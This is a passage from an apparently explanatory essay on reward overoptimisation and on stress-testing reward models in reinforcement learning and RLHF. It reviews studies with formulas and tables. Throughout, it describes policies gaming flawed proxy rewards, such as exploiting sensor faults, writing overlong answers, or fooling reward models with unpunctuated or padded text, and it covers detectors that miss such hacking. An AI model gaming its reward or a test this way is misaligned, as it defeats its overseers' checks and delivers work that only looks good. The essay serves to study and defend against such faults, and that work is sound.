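Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of $\hat x$, the expected true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

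where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is the noise. If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of only 2. If more comparisons cut the noise variance to a quarter, the expected true reward rises to 3.2.

The result is disappointing in both cases, but the true reward never falls as the proxy reward rises, so noise of this kind can't produce the downward part of the curve. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy leaves the range of answers in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better everywhere in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and a policy trained on it writes answers far longer than anyone wants. They didn't isolate this cause, but it fits the coverage argument that extra comparisons help much less if they come from the same range as before.

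### What larger models and more comparisons change

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With 90,000 comparisons for fitting, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although the pattern was less clear. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

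The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, too few to establish a trend. Their policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their peak gold rewards at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar for both. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks learned harmful behaviour that smaller ones did not. Those networks trained from scratch, so their size may have determined whether they could learn the behaviour at all, while both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write fluent answers.

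The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline is still uncertain.

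### How far do more comparisons raise the peak?

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified case in which every possible response has its own independent, normally distributed true reward. The gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

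$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt.

The data term comes from coverage. $M$ comparisons show at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest, so choosing among the rest is no better than choosing at random. The best response shown improves only slowly as more are shown, because exceptionally good ones are rare. If $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the policy is allowed to move further than the data can guide it. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about ln 10, or 2.3.

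Real reward models can learn about one response from another, so the result from this simplified case might not apply to them. To test whether it does, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They fitted smaller models to the labels and looked for the highest gold reward that each could produce. This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation. When they added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95 to 96%.

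The returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, and a second gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons according to this formula. This estimate is very uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well and would require only 150 million. Either number is far more than human raters could label for one robot task. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ selection and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning, so they have not yet tested the formula on a policy that was actually trained.

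### Testing one half of the data against the other

Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold reward. Bai and colleagues tried a check that needs only human labels. They split about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot answers in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and scored the policy with the other throughout training.

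The two reward models gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training began to score the policy higher than the other model did, because the policy had started to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the data. Both models were trained on comparisons from the same raters and the same kind of conversations, so the gap shows that 70,000 comparisons were not enough to determine the reward at high scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

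The test needs no new labels, and disagreement between the two halves is useful evidence of a problem, but the test can miss faults that both halves share. If raters prefer broken links, both models will reward broken links and their scores will agree, so agreement is weak evidence that the reward is sound. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss shared faults. In a separate check, new human comparisons showed that the policies had improved, but by less than the reward model predicted.

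### Do these results apply to simulators?

The overoptimisation curves come from language models, and Gao and colleagues say that someone still needs to confirm them elsewhere. The general pattern probably holds in other settings, since the Riverraid result had the same rise and fall with a hand-designed proxy and a very different agent. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ almost certainly change with the setting, and there are reasons to doubt that the same formulas apply.

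A language model begins as a sensible policy, so its KL divergence from this starting policy measures how far it has moved from sensible behaviour. Many simulated agents begin by acting at random, so a large divergence may just mean that the agent has learned to drive. It would be better to measure divergence from a reference policy, such as the model of human driving that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

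Small changes also add up over long episodes. The divergence over an episode is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so a divergence of 0.01 per step becomes 10 after 1,000 steps. Choosing the best of 60,000 complete episodes produces the same divergence. Each action also changes what the agent meets next, so a slight change in steering can take a car somewhere no rater has seen.

Smooth curves also can't predict sudden changes like those in Pan and colleagues' simulators. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may stop being accurate if more capable models start to manipulate the reward model.

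But in a simulator, the true reward can replace the gold model. Designers can save the policy at regular intervals, score each version with the true reward and see where the scores start to fall. They would have to repeat this after changing the training reward or training for longer, because the last version they tested may come just before the peak.

### Corruption that no amount of experience reveals

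Training data can include the relevant situation thousands of times and still not reveal the problem. Suppose a glucose sensor reads a healthy 139 whenever it loses contact with the skin. An insulin policy trained on its readings could learn that a loose sensor is good for the patient. One blood test would reveal the error, but a million readings from the loose sensor would not, because they would all be 139.

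According to Everitt and colleagues, this problem arises because an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the state corrupts the reward, as the shower does for the house robot, nothing the agent observes in other states contradicts the corrupted reward.

The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and the agent doesn't know which, if either. The agent observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

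| What the agent can observe | True rewards of states 1 and 2 that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Each state's reward only from that state | 0 and 0; 0 and 1; 1 and 1 |
| Both rewards from both states, with the same result | 0 and 1 |

If the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, then state 2 may be corrupt and really worth 0, or state 1 may be corrupt and really worth 1. Visiting the states again gives the same two numbers, so the uncertainty never shrinks. If each state instead reports both rewards and the reports agree, they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the example rules out.

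More generally, if at most $q$ states corrupt the observations the agent makes there, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 2$, observations from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and form a majority. A single observation also works if it comes from a state known to be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors.

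Even these cross-checks fail if there is no limit on the corruption. For every true reward function there is an opposite one, with good and bad reversed, and under some pattern of corruption the agent would observe the same rewards from both. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which even an agent designed to allow for corruption ends up in nearly the worst possible state, because it cannot distinguish corrupt rewards from accurate ones.

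The voting result assumes that errors depend on where the observation is made. This is reasonable for a loose sensor or a bucket over the agent's head, but not for raters who consistently prefer rough scratching, because they make the same mistake about every recording. Five such raters are no better than one, and the two halves of Bai and colleagues' data could contain the same fault for the same reason.

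### When do larger datasets help?

Collecting more comparisons is still worthwhile. In Bai and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of comparisons doubled. Shen and colleagues also found gains on new comparisons from the same source. The dataset that benefited most gained 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling.

The gains were much less reliable on tasks from other sources, where more comparisons often made no difference and sometimes made the reward model worse. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from a more general one. A designer who needs a reward for wet roads would probably learn more from a few thousand wet drives than from another hundred thousand dry ones.

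Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, make the best case for using more data. They built 15 million comparisons from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and fitted reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. As the data grew, models of every size got steadily better at detecting well-written answers that were wrong or irrelevant, the kind a policy might learn to produce. On maths, programming and factual questions, mainly the larger models improved.

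But results on tests of people's subjective preferences did not clearly improve. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the raters in those tests favoured long or elaborate answers, while their models became more neutral about style. The tests may therefore be flawed. Still, comfort during assistance is also a subjective preference, and it is one of the aims for which designers most need a learned reward.

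Label quality also matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, added 12 million unchecked comparisons from public sources to a small, carefully checked set, and the reward model did no better. When they filtered and corrected the comparisons first, performance kept improving as they added more.

A smaller experiment suggests why. The original reward model scored an average of 71.0 on benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score to 71.4. Labels from people who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and tools for running code raised it to 74.2. The better-equipped raters could catch errors that the others would have missed however many answers they judged. The equivalent for the scratching robot would be to show raters the contact force next to the video.

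Benchmark scores like these don't rule out exploitation, and they aren't consistent with each other. As reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on one popular benchmark, their scores on seven newer ones sometimes rose, but also fell or stayed the same.

### Choosing comparisons where the reward is weak

The most useful comparisons are often those that address a known weakness. Liu and colleagues first checked their reward model against labels that people had verified. For each verified comparison, they then looked for up to eight similar ones to add to the training data. The number depended on $p$, the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

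$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A comparison that the model got wrong added eight more, one it got right with probability 0.6 added four, and one it got right with probability 0.95 added one.

Designers can also use data augmentation, which means making new training examples from existing ones. Liu and colleagues did this with millions of comparisons they had discarded because the label seemed wrong. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers and put the pairs back, which raised their best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. This only works if the original label was wrong. Swapping two equally good answers adds noise.

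Designers can use a simulator to create the missing situations directly. For example, a designer could take recordings of a robot bringing a spoon to a patient's mouth, continue the movement until the spoon is behind the head, and label the original as better than the extended version. Adding 100 such comparisons to a set of 10,000 would make them about 1% of the data. If they occurred by chance in one comparison in 100,000, collecting 100 of them would take about 10 million comparisons.

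New recordings of the policy can supply situations that nobody foresaw, as they did in the Atari study. Bai and colleagues tested two datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from their earliest chatbot, while the other mixed these with answers from later, better-trained versions. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Their formula predicts that refitting the reward model $k$ times, at equal distances along the way, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold reward. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$, and doubling that would take 16 rounds. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each refitted model is as good as the first one was at the start.

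New comparisons can still leave a gap if the instructions to raters exclude the behaviour the designers want. To study harmful answers, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke the chatbot and always choose the more harmful of two replies. The conversations became steadily worse, so the data contained few examples of thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Some of the resulting policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers considered collecting more data of the same kind but concluded that raters should choose the best reply instead. They found the fault, which the size of the dataset would not have revealed, by looking at what the trained policies did.

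## How is a reward channel stress-tested?

Bai and colleagues discovered only after training that their chatbots gave needless therapy advice. A stress test is a deliberate search for such faults, in the form of situations or policies that the reward scores incorrectly. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources and to train agents only on a reward that passes them.

| Stage | Test | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
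|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Rank recorded episodes | An agreed order, with disasters included | Known outcomes in the wrong order | Outcomes nobody recorded |
| | Score scripted exploits | A short program for each exploit | Loopholes someone has thought of | All other loopholes |
| | Corrupt sensors and labels | Control over readings and labels | Rewards that rise when a part fails | Faults in parts nobody altered |
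| | Make harmless changes to the input | Changes that should not matter | Reliance on irrelevant features | Errors that survive the change |
| | Measure the distance to another reward | A second reward and varied test data | Differences in what the rewards favour | Differences outside the test data |
| By training | Optimise hard and record a withheld measure | Training runs and a measure that the reward doesn't use | Exploits that the agent can find | Exploits that need a stronger agent |
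| | Compare several reward models | Separately fitted models | Errors specific to one model | Errors that all the models share |
| During training | Compare the agent with a trusted policy | A policy of acceptable quality | Unusual behaviour | Harm that looks ordinary |

The tests in the table work on both hand-designed and learned rewards. If people can read the reward function, its designers can also use the sanity checks from the driving audit.

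### Ranking episodes that include disasters

In the first test, people rank a fixed set of recordings from best to worst, and testers check whether the returns give the same ranking. Ordinary recordings may contain no disasters, but testers can use a script to stage some in a simulator.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures the agreement with a number called the trajectory alignment coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives its formula as

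$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

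*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports the rank correlation between learned rewards and the simulator's own reward for five ways of learning a reward, with the simulator's reward used in place of a person. The best method reached 0.72 on a walking robot, 0.88 on a running one and 0.63 on a humanoid that has to stand. Without ties, 0.88 means that the learned reward and the simulator's reward put 94% of pairs of recordings in the same order. The recordings came from training runs, so these figures give little evidence of how the learned rewards would score a staged disaster.

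The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. For example, the driving formula with a collision penalty of 50 might be tested on 20 recordings of a 10-kilometre trip, with 18 safe arrivals, one parked car and one crash halfway. The arrivals score close to 10,000 points, the crash about 4,950 and the parked car zero. If the formula orders the arrivals correctly, its only mistake is scoring the crash above the parked car, so it gets 189 of the 190 pairs right and has a coefficient of 0.99. Testers should therefore list the pairs that involve a disaster separately and reject a reward that gets any of them wrong.

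### Scripted exploits and broken sensors

A scripted exploit is a short program written to cheat, such as one that parks a car on the ramp or holds a spoon behind a patient's head. If it earns more reward than an acceptable policy, the reward has a loophole. Two hand-written movement programs exposed the flawed humanoid reward this way. The test takes seconds and doesn't depend on a training algorithm finding the exploit. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the exploit first. However, when a trained agent finds an exploit, testers can turn it into a script for testing the next version of the reward.

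Testers feed the reward false sensor readings and check whether the return goes up. They can freeze a sensor, add a constant error, delay its readings or disconnect it. Suppose the glucose sensor freezes at 139 while the patient's real level is 65. The glucose simulator's medical risk penalty is 30.8 per step at 65 and zero at 139, so over a 288-step day the frozen sensor keeps about 8,900 points of penalty out of the return. A reward that penalized an unchanging reading as a fault would pass this test.

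Little published evidence shows how broken sensors affect rewards in larger simulators. Pan and colleagues list earlier studies of faulty sensors, but these use small grid worlds or theory.

Testers should corrupt the labels in two ways. Flipping some at random shows whether the reward model tolerates errors from careless raters, and most models do. The harder test is to flip labels in one situation only. For the scratching robot, testers could reverse a growing share of the comparisons between gentle and rough scratching, refit the model each time, and note when it starts to score rough scratching higher. If a few dozen consistent mistakes are enough to cause this, the designers need more labels for that situation, from raters who can see the contact force.

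### Changes that should not matter

A reward should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. In the reaching task, for example, testers could rotate the whole scene around the base of the arm. The distance between fingertip and target stays the same, so the reward should too. Tien and colleagues' reaching network would probably fail this test, because it rewarded movement in the wrong direction along one axis.

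The largest tests of this kind use reward models for language. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) modifies RewardBench, a popular benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. It applies 28 kinds of change, including typing errors, paraphrases, extra spaces around punctuation and rows of quotation marks, none of which should alter which answer is better.

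One of the changes exposed a shortcut in the benchmark. In its maths questions, every correct answer put the final result in a box, and every wrong answer put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Such a model had relied partly on the format instead of the mathematics.

All ten leading models tested lost accuracy when their inputs were changed. Some did worse than guessing under the more adversarial changes, such as adding a comment reading "bad" after every line of correct code. Among the seven models that give each answer a score, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

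Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way.

| Questions | Usual training: original | Usual training: changed | Paraphrase training: original | Paraphrase training: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult conversation | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
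| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On safety questions, the second model loses fewer points but still ends up less accurate. Testers need to look at accuracy after the change as well as the size of the drop, because a model that guesses at random would show no drop at all. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, so some of them may slightly change the meaning, and part of the loss may not reflect a flaw in the reward model.

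### Do benchmark scores predict good training?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most sections, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. The best model in the paper's table averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting answers that stray from the question but only 66.3% at checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u.

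Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, partly because of the new format. If a model gets 90% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Real errors probably overlap, which would make this effect smaller.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results when a reward model picks the best of several answers. The scores are a less complete guide for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could train a much worse policy if the two came from different families of language model.

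*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated with worse results after training. Wu and colleagues suspect that developers have fitted their models too closely to the benchmark. Testers can guard against this by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

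In a simulator, testers can compare a learned reward directly with the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different values can favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores both changes.

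EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random starting states from the same distribution. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, EPIC replaces the reward $R$ with

$$C(R) = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left[m(s') - \bar m\right].$$

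Suppose a designer has added the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Writing $\bar\Phi$ for the average potential, the shaping adds the following to each part of the formula:

| Part of the formula | What the shaping adds |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\,m(s')$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-m(s)$ | $-\gamma\bar\Phi + \Phi(s)$ |
| $-\gamma\,\bar m$ | $-\gamma^2\bar\Phi + \gamma\bar\Phi$ |

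The right-hand column adds up to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same $C(R)$.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a set of test steps and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of √0.01 = 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives √0.25 = 0.5. Identical rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1. The square root keeps the distance noticeable even when the correlation is close to 1.

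Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid. Both lead to the same best route when every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. On a slippery floor, the best policy under one of the rewards takes a different route to stay away from a cliff. Training an agent on a dry floor would not have revealed this difference.

### The reward that passed two tests out of three

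The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps the testers use to compute it. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted rewards by several methods and also designed one, called Mirage, to fool the test. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does.

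Each reward's distance from the true one was measured on steps from a policy that moves at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The last column shows the true return of a policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixed steps | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
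| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the best of the five rewards when tested on steps from the random or expert policy, but training on it produces one of the two worst policies. The random policy rarely gets around the wall to the spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture gets past the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the spot often enough to reveal the fault. For a driving reward, testers would want steps from good driving, random driving, and random driving that starts in unusual places.

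For the other four rewards, a small distance predicted a good policy, even in a second maze with the wall moved. A low-precision estimate of the distance took 17 seconds in a simpler task, so it is practical to compare many rewards.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If no step is more than $K$ times as common under the two best policies as in the test data, the true return lost by training on the other reward is at most

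$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a typical size of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the limit is $160K$, and $K$ is at least 1. A policy that earns 1 point at every step has a discounted return of only 100, so the limit rules out very little. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. Roughly, this means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment.

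Learned rewards pose another problem for EPIC, which removes shaping by computing the reward for jumping from one state to a random other one, including physically impossible jumps. A written formula usually gives a sensible value for these jumps, but a network may not, because its training data contained none. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this leads to inaccurate values.

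### Training an agent to find the faults

Testers find out what an agent will do with a reward, which direct comparisons don't show, by training an agent for much longer than they intend to in practice. During the run, they record a measure that neither the reward nor the designers use to choose between versions. For the scratching robot, this could be peak contact force. If the reward keeps rising while the withheld measure gets worse, the agent has found an exploit. Repeating the run with a new agent also shows whether a learned reward works only for the agent it was trained alongside.

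A clean result from ordinary training is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent looks for reward and finds faults only along the way. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model specifically to find bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Its own reward uses the target model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

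$T$ is the target model's average score for ordinary answers to the same question, $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and $C$ is large enough that the second line is always worse than the first. With $\lambda = 2$ and $T = 0$, a good answer that both models score at 1.5 earns 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. An answer that the target scores at 1.5 and the second model at −2 earns 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, so training moves towards answers on which the two models disagree.

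One experiment treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. Under the strict definition, an attack succeeded if it produced an answer that the target scored above average and the large model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attack produced such an answer for every test question after four attempts at each. Ordinary training, continued for three times as long as gave the best results, produced one for only 1.3% of questions. Overtraining therefore missed faults that a directed search found, at least in this setting.

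The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, as judged by people and other language models. The reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

The test's main weakness is the second reward model, $R_2$. If both models overrate the same bad answer, the search is unlikely to find it. A simulator allows a better test, in which the true reward replaces $R_2$ and the agent searches directly for behaviour with a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

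### Disagreement as a warning

When several reward models fitted to the same task start to give different scores, the disagreement can serve as a warning. Bai and colleagues checked for this with two models, each fitted to one half of their data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fitted 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five language models they had trained from scratch with different random seeds.

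The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on a summarising task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy trained on one of them. Models built on the same language model disagreed less and tended to overrate the same answers, so disagreement is a better warning sign when the reward models are built on different language models.

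Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement predicts quality. They found almost no correlation among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the answers from their attack, where disagreement was high. High disagreement is therefore a useful warning of low quality, but small differences in disagreement mean little.

Low disagreement can be the more dangerous sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ reward models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If none of the models scores consistently higher than the others, then

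$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

For five models with $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

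As the models share more of their errors, their average score becomes less reliable, and they also disagree less, so their disagreement gives a weaker warning. At an error correlation of 0.8, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

Detecting an error that all five models share requires information from outside the models. Suppose they all overrate rough scratching by 2 points. Their scores would be exactly the same if rough scratching really were 2 points better and the models were right, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

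Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and chatbots gave formulaic answers too often. Averaging the scores of five reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate these problems.

### Watching the agent during training

Pan and colleagues wanted a warning that works without the true reward, which people may rarely or never observe in traffic control or an epidemic. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, a detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic.

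The detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which stay finite even when one policy takes an action that the other never would. The detector then takes either the average of these distances over the run or their range (largest minus smallest).

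The results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic / acceptable policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
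| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no political cost | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the range-based detector did far better than those based on averages, perhaps because the harmful decisions happen on a few days and an average over the whole run dilutes them. But a designer who doesn't yet know how the agent will misbehave can't tell which detector to choose.

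The figures are also imprecise. The first row has only 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of policies, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise a score by almost 5 points. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and in the epidemic simulation that reward includes the doubtful political penalty.

A more basic difficulty is that distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm, since a much better driver would also differ from a mediocre one. The trusted policy may never have encountered the situations that a strange policy gets into, so its choices there may be a poor guide. I would treat an alarm from such a detector as a reason to watch recordings of the agent, and the absence of an alarm as weak evidence of safety.

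Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report better figures for six detectors that run during training in 15 simulated environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking. Two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward, so they can't work without it. Another checks that the reward code is unchanged, which is an easy safeguard for that part of the channel.

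The share of correct alarms would fall if hacking were rare. If half of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the reported figures would imply a false alarm in about 23% of normal episodes. At the same error rates, if only 1% of episodes involved hacking, about 96% of the alarms would be false. The paper also describes the same 2,156 episodes in one place as free of hacking, which makes its results harder to trust.

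### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies to one reward, one agent and one environment. New labels produce a new reward model, so testers have to repeat every test. If only the agent changes, testers only need to repeat the tests that involve training, because the rankings and scripted exploits will give the same results as before.

| Change | Reason to test again | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
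| New data for the reward model | Refitting can undo earlier corrections | All of them |
| Larger policy network | Behaviour in the merge changed suddenly at a certain size | Hard training at the new size, and comparison with a trusted policy |
| Policy from another family of language model | The same reward model may train it badly | Hard training |
| Longer training | The Riverraid agent's true reward rose and then fell | Hard training beyond the new length |
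| Finer control | In traffic, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed level | Hard training with a withheld measure |
| New or better sensors | The agent can react to things it could not detect before | Sensor corruption, then hard training |
| New environment | Situations that never arose may become common | Rankings, scripts and distances with new recordings, then hard training |

The last row covers a fault that can stay hidden however long the agent trains in the old environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent's learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behavior looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

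For gradual changes, such as longer training, testers can schedule repeat tests, for instance each time the number of training steps doubles. Behaviour can also change suddenly, so they should test at the final size and training length as well.

### Testing without the true reward

Most of these tests need a person or system that can supply the right answer, and outside a simulator, a hospital or road authority often has neither.

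Some tests don't require a formula for the correct reward. Testers can break a sensor or rotate a scene if they know how the reward should change, or that it should stay the same. They can also stage a few disasters and rank the outcomes, since a parked car is clearly better than a crash. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards produced by different methods and trusting the largest group, because several methods arrived at a similar result. This is weak support if the methods all used the same raters.

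The usual substitute for the true reward is a better judge, such as a larger reward model or a panel of experts. Afrin and Shihab show that when testers rely on just one judge, its errors look like errors shared by all the reward models. If the judge underrates an answer by 1 point, every reward model seems to overrate that answer by 1 point more than it does. They propose using two judges whose errors are unrelated, and counting an error as shared only to the extent that it shows up against both. For the scratching robot, the two judges could be a force sensor and the patient's own rating, since a fault in the sensor is unlikely to coincide with a patient's misjudgement. Two language models would be a poor choice because they may well make the same mistakes.

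## Can training be made safer when the reward is known to be flawed?

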